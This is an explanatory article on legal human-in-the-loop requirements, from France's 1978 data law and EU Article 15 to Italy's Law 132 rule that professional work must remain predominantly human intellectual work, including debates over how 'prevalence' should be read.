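# Human-in-the-loop requirements and the rule that professional work must remain human intellectual work

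## What human-in-the-loop rules require and where they came from

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that lets software contribute to a decision about someone, or to a professional's work for a client, only if a person remains involved. Such rules are older than modern AI. France passed one in 1978, the European Union spread the idea to its member states in 1995, and legislators have since written versions for courts, public offices, medicine and the professions. These versions differ widely in what the person must do.

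Suppose a bank's software scores a loan applicant and drafts a refusal letter, and an employee opens the file, signs the letter and sends it. Banks already do something like this. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), they let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The employee's signature may add a lot if the employee noticed that the software had counted a repaid debt as an open one, or can explain the refusal when the applicant calls. It adds nothing if the employee signs whatever the software drafts. The applicant can't tell whether the employee checked the decision, because the letter looks the same either way.

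Since 20 November 2026, French borrowers refused credit after an automated analysis have been able to ask for an explanation and a human review, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). The value of that right depends on what the reviewer does with the file.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual term for the employee's position, "human in the loop", is loosely defined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation (a user who must prevent harm), autonomous weapons (a person who authorises a grave act) and machine learning (people whose responses help train the system). In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the phrase as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which matches how most regulators think, but then criticise that definition as misleading.

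In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. The employee is a gate if the refusal letter waits in a queue until they sign it, and a switch if the letter goes out at six o'clock unless they stop it.

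Baum and Laux treat the move from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto as a change of kind, because silence blocks the action under the first arrangement and permits it under the second. The difference can look slight because the two are adjacent levels on an established scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer acts if a human approves. At the next, which gives the machine more authority, the human has a limited time to veto.

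Their test is about causes, not quality. A mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so an employee who signs without reading is fully in the loop. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on the process in question. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A bank could likewise make an employee the gate for refusals and only a switch for approvals.

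For people on the loop, the timing of oversight affects what they can correct. Someone who monitors the letters before they are sent can still stop a particular refusal, while a Friday audit of the week's refusals can only change how the system treats later applicants, unless the bank reopens old files. People can also set limits in advance, for example by barring the software from refusing anyone whose income it could not verify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. That arrangement scales well, but harm to individuals is discovered late. The same work rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest, and recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or where the people affected are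 vulnerable.

Practitioners seem to expect mandatory human approval steps to disappear. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) quotes practitioners who almost all treat a human in the loop as today's default, and many of them expect a move to people on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. One participant, who works on defence surveillance, was an exception. National law in that field requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and the participant said explicitly that the law, not the technology, kept a person in the loop.

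### Three kinds of rule

Legislators have written human involvement into law in three main ways.

A support-only rule allows AI to assist with a task but not to perform its core. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) allows AI in the intellectual professions, such as law, medicine and accountancy, where the client buys a professional's judgement, only for "instrumental and support activities", and requires that human intellectual work prevail.

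A reserved decision is one that only a person, often a licensed one, may take. The same Italian law always reserves to the judge "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", along with the assessment of facts and evidence and the making of orders. How much of the preparation software may do is a separate question.

The duty of effective oversight applies to the system as a whole. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively" while those systems are in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) say that effective oversight "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", and they count the risks that human intervention itself introduces. Baum and Laux describe an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, who need not take part in every decision. They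 conclude that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than requiring a person to sign off on every decision.

A bank can comply with one of these rules and break another. Suppose a credit officer reads the software's complete analysis, agrees with it and decides. That would satisfy a rule reserving the decision to a credit officer, but a support-only rule might well forbid it because the software did most of the thinking. Suppose instead that nobody signs the decisions, while a trained team watches the refusals and can halt them. The bank could then have a good case under a duty of oversight but none under a rule reserving the decision to an officer.

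### France in 1978, Europe in 1995

The oldest of these provisions is in France's data protection law of January 1978, whose final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Article 2 covered decisions that involve an appraisal of human conduct. It barred courts from basing such a decision on automated processing that yields a profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis ("seul fondement") for the decision, so a bank could use a score if it also considered something else. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

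The distinction remained forty years later, when the French parliament was revising its data protection law. *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) redrafted the passage, and the version the committee adopted kept an outright ban for court decisions and a "sole basis" test for other decisions.

Few countries followed France at first. According to Bygrave (2000) in *Minding the machine*, less than a handful had such provisions before the European Union (1995) included one in Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive. That article gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or other significant effects and is based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness. It did not distinguish between courts and other bodies. In effect, it reserved these decisions for humans without specifying which human had to be involved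 or how much that person had to do.

In its 1992 commentary on an earlier draft of the directive, which Bygrave quotes, the European Commission accepted that a lender could grant loans on a score alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant, for instance by delaying its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave doubted that favorable decisions need no checking. He gives the example of a customer who thinks her automated loan offer is fine, although the program ignored details of her life that would have earned her a larger loan on better terms. She might have had no right to object, because the directive had an exception for contracts in which the customer got what she asked for.

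The word "solely" posed a deeper problem. Article 15 would cover no decisions if the word were read strictly, since some person always wrote the program, but a loose reading would let any signature exempt a decision. Bygrave proposed a middle reading, in which a decision still counts as solely automated if it is only "formally ascribed to a person" and nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final. On that reading, the employee who signs unread letters would not have taken the bank outside Article 15. But Bygrave also compared the right to a house of cards, because it depended on several uncertain conditions at once and fell if any one of them failed. The directive's successor, the GDPR, kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing" in its Article 22, titled *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

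*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that if a regulation does not cover systems in which a human plays a role, organisations gain by saying they have a human in the loop while staying vague about what that human does.

### What the person is there to do

The Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting the directive. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the chance to do so if institutions decide on their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

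Those are different worries, and later lawmakers have added more. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible reasons for putting a person in the loop, including some that have little to do with the quality of the decision, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs. They find that policymakers rarely state their reason, even though different reasons call for different arrangements.

The most familiar purpose of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a system with which Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud and then took money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were wrong. This was not a controlled comparison, and the reviewers may have seen different cases, but a great many false accusations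 still got past them. To catch errors, a person needs time and information that the software lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. The person need not approve every decision to serve this purpose. A bank might well find more mistakes by having a small expert team examine the doubtful refusals than by having a tired employee sign all of them.

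The expert team would do little for the applicant's dignity, though. Bygrave suggests that part of the wrong may lie in being judged by a machine. If so, the applicant needs someone to hear her side before the decision is final, even if the hearing doesn't make the bank's decisions more accurate. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator may want a human involved even if the system then performs somewhat worse.

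Human-in-the-loop rules also come from a wish for someone to answer for the result. This requires an identifiable person and, in fairness, one who had real control. The person held responsible may lack that control, as happened in the collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*. By Crootof and colleagues' account, the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed the helmsmen to transfer steering control without realizing it. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. The captain could be blamed, but it is much less clear that his presence made the ship safer.

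Trust between client and professional is a narrower reason. It is the stated reason for one part of the Italian law, the requirement that professionals tell clients about the AI they use. A client who picks a lawyer for her judgement wants that lawyer's judgement, and would not get it from a competent stranger checking the output somewhere else, no matter how many errors the stranger caught.

Crootof and colleagues argue that people and machines working together have failings that neither has alone. They use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that one person in the loop will serve all these ends while the machine keeps doing what it does well. The name comes from an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

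### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Two of those failings recur throughout the law on this subject. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different conclusion. The Commission feared this in 1992. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without examining it.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping can occur separately, though people often confuse them. Suppose the bank employee reads the whole file and sees payslips that contradict the software's estimate of the applicant's income, but signs the refusal anyway, assuming the system has already taken the payslips into account. This employee is conscientious but shows automation bias. Another employee may think poorly of the software and still rubber-stamp all its decisions because the queue is long and the manager counts signatures.

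Baum and Laux add a distinction that helps explain why diligence may not be enough. Some people use a system's output alongside a judgement they could have formed without it, like a judge who weighs a risk score with the rest of the case. Others perceive the case through the system, like a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software draws them. The more a reviewer depends on the system to perceive the case, the less the reviewer has to check it against. An employee who sees only the score and the draft letter is poorly placed to disagree, however carefully she reads them.

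Rubber-stamping can also suit the organisation. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the concern that bodies will add superficial human involvement to escape their legal obligations, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that perfunctory review then works as a "compliance device". The two failings probably need different remedies. Shorter queues would help the employee who has no time to read, but would do little for the one who read the payslips and deferred to the score. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests making reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system, and rates this as probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though it is still unclear which kinds of written reasons improve decisions.

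## Italy's rule that AI may only support professional work

Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows AI only to support work in the intellectual professions. The rule concerns who does the work, whereas most human-in-the-loop rules concern who takes a decision. Parliament didn't define how much of the work has to be the professional's own.

### What Article 13 requires

The article, published in Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, has two paragraphs. The first limits the use of AI systems in the intellectual professions to "instrumental and support activities" for the professional's own activity, "with prevalence of the intellectual work" contracted for. The second, meant to secure the client's trust, requires the professional to give the client information about the AI systems used in "clear, simple and exhaustive" language.

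The first paragraph contains two tests, one for the kind of task and one for the balance of the whole job, and a professional can pass one and fail the other. Suppose an accountant writes nine tenths of a tax opinion herself and lets software settle the one contested point, whether a payment counts as income. Her work prevails in quantity, but settling the contested point is hard to describe as support. An engineer might have the opposite problem if software performs fifty small tasks on a project. Each task is plainly ancillary, but together they may leave little of the engineer's own work in the result.

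The law doesn't define "instrumental" or "support". Its Article 2 defines AI systems, AI models and data, and refers to the AI Act for everything else, but the Act doesn't define these words either. In ordinary usage, an instrumental activity is a means to the professional's work, such as transcribing a client meeting or translating a contract. Support is closer to the work itself, such as writing a first draft or listing likely objections. The distinction soon becomes unclear, because even searching for relevant judgments involves deciding which ones are relevant.

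A court might use the AI Act to interpret "support", since Article 1(2) of the Italian law requires the law to be interpreted in conformity with the Act. Article 6(3) of the Act excludes certain systems from the high-risk class, including some that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The EU legislators wrote that list for another purpose, but it would help define "support". Polishing a finished opinion or assembling the material for one would count, but writing the opinion from a one-line instruction would be much harder to include.

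"Prevalence" is even harder to interpret. The text gives no unit of measurement and doesn't specify what the intellectual work must outweigh. The word "human" doesn't appear in the text either, but readers reasonably infer it because the client contracts for the professional's work.

The duty to inform clients is easier to apply, although it has gaps. It covers the systems "used", which suggests that the firm must name the actual products, not just warn that it may use AI. A notice on the firm's website is probably not enough, because Article 13 has no clause like the one in Article 8 of the same law, which expressly allows a general website notice when researchers reuse health data. Article 13 is also stricter than Article 4, on personal data, which requires only clear and simple language. Article 13 adds "exhaustive", which can conflict with "simple". A complete list might include the firm's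 dictation and translation software, and a client reading it may not notice the product that drafted her opinion.

The professional need not explain which tasks each system performed, and the article doesn't specify when to tell the client. It doesn't require the client's consent or allow the client to waive the first paragraph by consenting. A client willing to pay 200 euros for a machine-drafted opinion and a quick check may be unable to buy that from a lawyer.

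### The Civil Code behind the wording

Lawyers would recognise "prevalence" from the Civil Code of 1942. Article 2222 defines the contract of a self-employed worker, who undertakes to produce a work or service for payment with labour that is predominantly the worker's own ("prevalentemente proprio") and without being the client's subordinate. The test compares the worker's labour with capital and other people's labour. A joiner who makes tables in her workshop falls under this contract. If she opens a factory, which she is free to do, she becomes an entrepreneur and different rules govern her sales. Article 13 seems to turn this test for sorting contracts into a limit on how professionals may work.

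The Code has a separate chapter on the intellectual professions. *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali* (Fabiano, 2025) describes the contract for intellectual work as a type of self-employment contract, with special rules that distinguish it from business activity. Under Article 2229, statutes determine which of these professions require entry in a register, and professional bodies keep the registers and discipline their members under state supervision. Article 2232 requires the professional to perform the engagement personally. The professional may use substitutes and assistants, under his or her own direction and responsibility, if the contract or custom allows it and it is compatible with the object of the service.

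The Code therefore contains two ideas of personal work. The general rule depends on how much of the labour is the worker's own. Under the rule for professionals, that share doesn't matter, so a senior partner with thirty associates may do a small fraction of the work on a case and still legally perform it personally. Article 13 takes its wording from the general rule but applies to professionals, which causes much of the uncertainty about prevalence.

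Fabiano treats the new article's permission to use AI as the latest step, perhaps not the last, in a long "industrialisation" of the professions. The drafters of 1942 had in mind what one historian calls the gentleman professional. As competition grew, professionals came to believe that their personal contribution was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Parliament lifted a 1939 restriction on professional companies in 1997, allowed companies of lawyers in 2001 and companies of professionals generally in 2011, and in 2017 let professionals form networks and consortia. Fabiano argues that, given this history, the permission should surprise nobody, even if AI looks at first like the opposite of intellectual work. The history fits the permissive half of Article 13 better than the restrictive half, because none of those reforms limited how much the new form of organisation could contribute.

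### Is an AI system like an assistant?

If an AI system counted as an assistant under Article 2232, it would be much easier to treat work it drafted as the lawyer's own. Suppose a trainee researches a question for two days and drafts an opinion, which the partner reviews for 40 minutes, corrects and signs. Few Italian lawyers would deny that the opinion is the partner's, because the trainee worked under the partner's direction and the partner is responsible for the result. A lawyer who directs an AI system and takes responsibility for its output does much the same thing.

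The comparison between using AI and delegating to a junior holds for responsibility. It would be strange if a lawyer could escape a claim by blaming software but not by blaming a trainee. The comparison also holds for the limits in Article 2232. Some engagements exclude delegation altogether, for example when a client has chosen an arbitrator for that person's judgement. The arbitrator would then be barred from delegating to either a junior or a machine.

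The comparison between AI and a trainee fails on the requirement that human work prevail. A trainee's draft is still human intellectual work, divided between two people, whereas using software to write the draft reduces the proportion of human work. A trainee can also explain why she left out an argument, has her own duties of confidentiality, and will eventually be subject to professional discipline in her own name. A partner can supervise only so many trainees, which limits how thinly supervision is spread, but there is no comparable limit on how many drafts a lawyer can generate with an AI system.

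Parliament must have seen some difference between AI and human assistants, because it imposed two requirements on the use of AI that Article 2232 doesn't impose on the use of assistants. A professional doesn't have to tell clients which trainee wrote the first draft, and no rule requires the professional's work to outweigh the trainee's. If AI were treated as just another assistant, the word "prevalence" would have no effect.

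A structural engineer's calculation software, by contrast, may do nearly all the arithmetic in a design, but no client thinks that the engineer's work no longer prevails. Clients see that work as choosing the model, the loads and the safety margins. This suggests that the amount of processing done by a machine can't be what matters, at least for calculation. Drafting legal advice may not be like calculation, since a lawyer often works out what she thinks by writing it down.

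### Three readings of prevalence

Prevalence could refer to hours worked, share of the output, or control of the decisive judgements. "Work" in Article 2222 means labour, which favours hours. The "object" of the contract could be the opinion the client receives, which favours output, though the rule's wording refers to intellectual work rather than its product. Article 3(3) of Italy's AI law supports the control reading because it requires respect for human autonomy and decision-making power in the development and application of AI. Fabiano also takes human self-determination to be the purpose of the rules on professionals.

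Suppose a company asks whether it can leave a supply contract early without paying a penalty. A lawyer spends 10 minutes writing instructions and uploading documents. An AI system runs for 6 minutes and produces a 4,000-word opinion that cites ten judgments. The lawyer reviews it in 40 minutes, rewrites 400 words and signs. Without AI, the opinion would have taken the lawyer eight hours.

Two lawyers could do all this very differently. Bianchi opens the contract, sees that the client sent its warning letter to the wrong address, and changes the advice from "leave now" to "send a new notice and wait sixty days". Verdi spends the 40 minutes improving the tone of the advice without opening the contract.

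| Reading of prevalence | Comparison | Bianchi | Verdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, by the clock | 50 minutes of lawyer against 6 of machine (89% human) | Complies | Complies |
| Hours, by labour replaced | 50 minutes of an eight-hour task (10% human) | Fails | Fails |
| Share of the output | 400 words of 4,000 (10% human) | Fails | Fails |
| Control of the decisive judgements | Who settled the point on which the advice turns | Complies | Fails |

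The hours reading can be interpreted in two ways, which give opposite answers. Counting words gives a single answer, but it treats Bianchi and Verdi alike. Only the control reading distinguishes Bianchi, who saved the client from an expensive mistake, from Verdi.

It is also the hardest to check from outside. Reading the opinion once at 200 words a minute takes 20 of Bianchi's 40 minutes, and checking ten judgments at two minutes each takes the other 20. Since she also read the contract, she must have skimmed the opinion or left some judgments unchecked. If one of the judgments was invented, as has happened in filings before Italian courts, she checked the point she thought decisive and missed another. The control reading therefore needs a minimum level of verification, and 40 minutes is probably too little for an opinion of this length.

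The neighbouring articles on doctors, public officials and judges provide an argument against this reading. In those articles, parliament expressly protected or reserved the decision for a person, and it could have used the same wording for lawyers and engineers if it had wanted only that. The best answer is that control of the decisive judgements requires more than a reserved decision does. Verdi decided to send the opinion, which would satisfy a rule reserving the decision, but he did not work out whether the company could leave the contract, which was the intellectual work the client had asked for. On this view, prevalence means that the professional has personally thought through the points on which the advice depends, no matter who typed the rest. This seems the most sensible reading of Article 13, but a court could still prefer a more quantitative one.

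### When an agent does a day's work

AI agents now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a measure designed for short drafts can give odd results for them. For example, a company about to buy another may want to know which of the target's 600 contracts let the other party leave if ownership changes. At ten minutes a contract, a lawyer would need 100 hours. An agent might read them all in three hours, flag 45 and write a report, and the lawyer might then spend two hours on the flagged contracts.

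Measured by time spent, the lawyer has done 40 per cent of the work and breaks the rule. If the law firm pays for faster processing and the agent finishes in one hour, the lawyer's share rises to 67 per cent and the firm complies, even though the lawyer has done the same work. A lawyer could also comply by working slowly. Measured by the human labour the agent replaces, the lawyer's share is 2 per cent, and it will keep falling as agents take on longer tasks, as will the lawyer's share of the output. If courts adopted either of these last two measures, Article 13 would in effect prohibit the use of agents for any substantial piece of professional work, a ban that parliament never debated.

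The control reading handles this case better, but still imperfectly. The lawyer exercised judgement on 45 contracts. The agent alone judged the other 555 to be safe, and one of them may contain a clause that ruins the purchase. The lawyer could read a random sample of 60 of those, which would take another ten hours. But if the agent had wrongly passed five contracts, the sample would have a 56 per cent chance of missing all five.

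The lawyer can control how the agent is set up. She can decide what counts as a change of ownership, tell the agent to flag every ambiguous clause, make it stop and ask when a contract refers to a missing annex, and read the twenty most valuable contracts herself whatever the agent reports. This is intellectual work, and a client may value it highly, but it is closer to supervising a process than to performing a service personally. If the prevalence requirement survives long-running agents, it will probably become a duty to choose in advance which judgements the agent may not make alone.

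### What happens on breach

Article 13 sets no penalty, and the decree that set up Italy's enforcement system for the AI Act a year later doesn't appear to add one. That decree, Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, took effect on 23 October and made the national cybersecurity agency the general market surveillance authority for AI, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. The government's explanatory report on the July draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), ties the sanctioning powers to Article 99 of the AI Act, which penalizes breaches of the Act. An accountant who leaves too much to software hasn't necessarily breached the Act. When the government wanted a consequence for breaking a national rule, it wrote one. For example, the draft makes a dismissal void if AI alone decided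 it.

The client can rely only on contract law. A professional who handles an engagement without the care the profession demands is liable for the loss under the Civil Code's general rules, and the client may be able to end the contract or withhold the fee. This works well if the advice was wrong. In Verdi's case, the company leaves the supply contract on an invalid notice, pays the penalty and sues. But it would win even without Article 13, because a lawyer who doesn't open the contract is careless whether or not they use AI.

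Article 13 matters more when the advice was right, but the client then has little to claim because she lost nothing by following it. She might argue that she paid for eight hours of a lawyer's thought and received 50 minutes. If the lawyer billed by the hour, that is false billing, which she can challenge without a rule about AI. If she paid a fixed price, she would have to persuade a court that human work has value apart from the quality of the result. Article 13 supports that argument because it makes the prevalence of intellectual work part of what a professional owes. It is unclear how much money a court would award for it. A breach of the duty to inform is easier to prove, because it depends on whether the client received the information, but the loss is just as hard to show.

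Article 13 might change one rule of liability. Under Article 2236 of the Civil Code, a professional who faces technical problems of special difficulty is liable for damage only in cases of intent or gross negligence. This leniency makes sense for someone who struggled with a hard problem and got it wrong. A client could argue that a professional who handed the problem to an AI system never faced it, and so doesn't deserve the protection. More specific rules may follow, as Orlando and Zampone (2026), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, list a separate draft decree of June 2026 on civil and criminal liability in connection with AI.

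Professional discipline seems the better fit, since a disciplinary body can punish conduct that caused no measurable loss. It can also demand documents from a member, whereas a client seldom learns how an opinion was produced. NT+ Diritto's *Riforma forense in "Gazzetta"* (2026) reports that Legislative Decree 216 of 2026, a new statute for the legal profession, took effect on 26 November and replaced a framework from 2012. The reformed disciplinary procedure will apply to complaints that arrive after the national bar council adopts its regulations, and to pending cases without an approved charge. In the meantime, a disciplinary panel that wanted to punish a breach of Article 13 would have to decide what "prevalence" means, and a lawyer could fairly object that nobody had defined it beforehand.

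### Does the law add a duty or not?

Article 3(5) of the same law makes the status of Article 13 uncertain. It provides that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act "for artificial intelligence systems" and for general-purpose AI models. But Article 13 appears to create two such obligations, because the AI Act does not require a lawyer's intellectual work to prevail over software and contains no general duty to tell clients which AI products a professional uses.

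One way to resolve the difficulty is to read Article 3(5) as covering only duties about AI systems as products, such as testing and documentation. Article 13 would then belong to the law of professional services, which Italy had long before AI. Fabiano quotes the report submitted with the bill, in which the government promised to accompany the EU framework "in the spaces proper to domestic law". Legal scholars have also treated Article 13 as a matter of work rather than technology. Ingrao and Marinelli, in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, comment on it together with the provisions on employment.

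The AI Act regulates users as well as products. A lawyer who uses an AI system at work is a deployer, the Act's term for a person or body that uses a system under their own authority. A national rule on which tasks deployers may give to AI looks like a new obligation for them, whatever field it belongs to. The Act's first recital also describes the regulation as preventing member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises the restriction. A professional accused of breaching Article 13 could rely on both points and ask the court to treat the article as a statement of principle.

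A court probably wouldn't read the prevalence requirement as having no effect, because the two provisions belong to the same law and judges generally try to give each some effect. The control reading would make this easier. If prevalence means that professionals must think through the decisive points of their own advice, it adds little to what Article 2232 already required of them. A quantitative cap on AI would be a new restriction on the use of a technology, so it would be much more open to challenge based on Article 3(5) and the recital. This argument doesn't cover the duty to inform clients, because the Civil Code had no equivalent.

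### Training and fees under Decree 179

Decree 179 doesn't define prevalence, but it gives the professional bodies a task that may lead them to define it. According to professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (2026), the national councils have six months to change their training rules and require a minimum number of hours on AI. That period ends in April 2027. According to the explanatory report, the courses would have technical, legal and ethical parts under the draft. The ethical part would include professionals' responsibilities when they use AI, their duty to inform clients, and the human-centred principle at the start of Law 132. It's difficult to teach such a course without taking a position on how much work a professional may leave to AI.

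The draft also extended these rules to courses promoted by groups of associations for professions without a register. The Civil Code's wording implies that some intellectual professions need no registration, so Article 13 may apply to, say, a business consultant whom no professional order can discipline. For health workers, the draft relied instead on an agreement between the state and the regions. Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) reports that the final decree also changes continuing medical education.

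Guidance from the professional orders is still limited. FNOMCeO (2025), the national federation of doctors' and dentists' orders, issued a circular on Law 132 soon after it passed. Its commentary on the health provisions restates the patient's right to be told about AI in a single sentence, close to the wording of the statute. That sentence gives doctors little guidance on what to tell patients or when.

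The decree is more contentious on fees. Italy's fair-fee law of 2023 protects professionals mainly against powerful clients such as banks, insurers and public bodies, using official parameters for what each service is worth. Article 49 of Decree 179, which was Article 46 in the July draft, provides that the use of AI "may entail a modulation" of the fair fee, with reference to the system's risk class. Ministers have twelve months to update the parameters. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati* (2026) points out that the article sets no percentages and grants no automatic increase. The idea that the adjustment should be upwards comes from the explanatory report, not the decree. For architects and engineers, the update includes the decree used to calculate the starting price in public tenders, as professione Architetto notes.

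The report argues for higher fees because riskier systems require additional skills, more checking and supervision, and greater responsibility from the professional. It says clients who want the benefit of such systems should pay for the work of keeping them safe. The Organismo congressuale forense (OCF), a representative body of Italian lawyers, fears that fees will fall instead. In an OCF note quoted by NT+ Diritto, Paolo Rossi and Vincenzo Caprioli warn that AI must not become "an alibi for paying lawyers' work less". The OCF wants the parameters to reflect risk, licences, cybersecurity, training, and the work of instructing AI systems and verifying their output.

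Both positions assume that AI makes professional work more demanding, which is true of only some work. In the supply contract example, AI cut eight hours to 50 minutes, and the lawyer would have far less to do than before even with three hours of careful checking. A client who learns this from the compulsory disclosure has a good reason to ask for a discount, so the OCF's worry is realistic.

The risk class is also a poor guide to how much checking a system's output needs. Under the AI Act, the class depends largely on the system's intended use. A system meant to help a judge research and apply the law is high-risk. The same model generally isn't high-risk when it helps a lawyer advise a client on a contract, although its mistakes are no easier to find. If the new parameters follow the classes closely, lawyers will seldom qualify for an increase on ordinary advice. A fee that rises with the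 risk class also gives professionals a reason to choose the riskier system when they have a choice.

The OCF's list contains a hint about how to assess the prevalence of human work under Article 13. If writing instructions and verifying output deserve payment, they are presumably intellectual work too, and should count as human work. Ministers who write that into the fee parameters would move some way towards the control reading, perhaps without intending to.

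### The case against the rule

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it is vague. A lawyer can't know in advance whether her use of AI on a case will comply, and two careful lawyers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Defenders can reply that private law is full of such standards. Nobody knows exactly how much care a diligent professional must take, yet courts have made that duty workable case by case. But Article 13 is unlikely to produce cases, because a client who received good advice has little reason to sue, and one who received bad advice can rely on ordinary negligence. Clarification will probably have to come from the professional orders, which know the work.

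A more hostile objection is that the article protects professionals from competition at their clients' expense. It prevents firms from selling cheap, mostly automated services under a professional's name, and the most likely buyers would have been people who can't afford eight hours of a lawyer's time. The OCF's resistance to lower fees is consistent with this suspicion. But the article restricts professionals and not their rivals, which is unusual for a protective rule. A software company that sells contract drafts directly to the public doesn't practise an intellectual profession, so Article 13 doesn't apply to it. Older law keeps such companies out of some markets by reserving certain activities for registered professionals. In the markets that remain open, Article 13 may even put professionals at a disadvantage.

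The most serious objection is that the rule will age badly. When parliament passed it, requiring human work to predominate could plausibly be seen as a guarantee of quality, but that justification weakens as AI gets better at the work. A professional's duty of care might eventually require her to use a system that finds problems people miss, and to follow it even when she is inclined not to, while Article 13 still required her work to outweigh the system's contribution. Defenders can answer that clients want more than accuracy from a professional. They also want someone who has understood their situation, owes them loyalty and will answer for the advice. This is a good reason to keep a responsible person at the centre of the service, but a weaker reason to require that person to do most of the work, unless clients care about that in itself. Those who do could ask for it in the contract.

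## Italy's rules for doctors, officials, judges and employers

Law 132's rules for doctors, public officials and judges reserve the decision to a human, whereas Article 13 protects the human share of the work. Each of these rules is worded differently. Employers had no such rule until a decree of October 2026. The table summarises the law as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale in 2025.

| Role | What AI may do | What stays with a person |
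|---|---|---|
| Doctors, Article 7(5) | Support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy | The decision, always |
| Public officials, Article 14(2) | Play an instrumental and supporting part in administrative decisions | The power to decide, and sole responsibility for the decision and the procedure |
| Judges, Article 15 | Help organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administration, under ministry rules | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, making orders |
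| Employers, Article 11 | Any use that is safe, reliable, transparent, non-discriminatory and compatible with human dignity | Nothing specified |

Under these formulas, software may do nearly all the work that leads to a diagnosis or a building permit, but it is hard to prove that a person made the decision.

### Doctors

Article 7(5) allows software to support a doctor by marking a nodule on a lung scan, putting the chance of cancer at 85 per cent and recommending a biopsy. It would not allow a hospital to book a biopsy automatically for every score above 80 per cent, because no doctor would have made the decision.

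The rule is harder to apply to negative results. A hospital saves the most time if software sorts 300 scans and nobody opens the 240 it classifies as normal. But telling a patient that nothing is wrong is also a medical decision, so a doctor presumably has to make it for each of the 240 scans, or at least decide that scans of this kind don't need a doctor's review. The article doesn't make clear whether such a general decision is enough.

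The article also reserves the decision to "those who practise the medical profession", which leaves unclear how it applies to nurses and other health workers who use AI. FNOMCeO's *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025) presents the article to the doctors' professional orders under the heading "medical act", which is narrower than the statute's own heading, the use of AI in healthcare and disability. On that view, the article protects doctors' control over medical decisions as well as protecting patients.

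Article 10 of the law sets up a national AI platform for healthcare, run by the agency for regional health services. The platform will give "non-binding suggestions" to doctors in daily practice and to health professionals taking charge of patients. It will also help members of the public get access to community health centres, but the law does not use the words "non-binding" for this function. A patient whom the software steers towards a later appointment may not see a doctor until then. Article 7(2) forbids the use of AI to restrict access to care by discriminatory criteria, but this does not cover triage decisions that are bad without being discriminatory.

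A doctor's signature is weak evidence that the doctor made the decision. A note of the doctor's own findings, written before opening the software's output, is much stronger evidence, as is a remark that relies on something the software didn't have, such as what the patient said in the room. The rate of overrides helps only if someone knows how often the software is wrong. If a doctor accepts all of 2,000 recommendations, the software may have been right every time, but if a later audit finds that 40 were wrong, the doctor missed all 40.

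Article 7 sets no penalty, so an injured patient has to rely on ordinary malpractice law. Because the law leaves the decision to the doctor, the doctor should not be able to blame the software. A doctor may reject the software's suggestion because it is "non-binding", but if the suggestion was correct, a court may still ask why the doctor rejected it.

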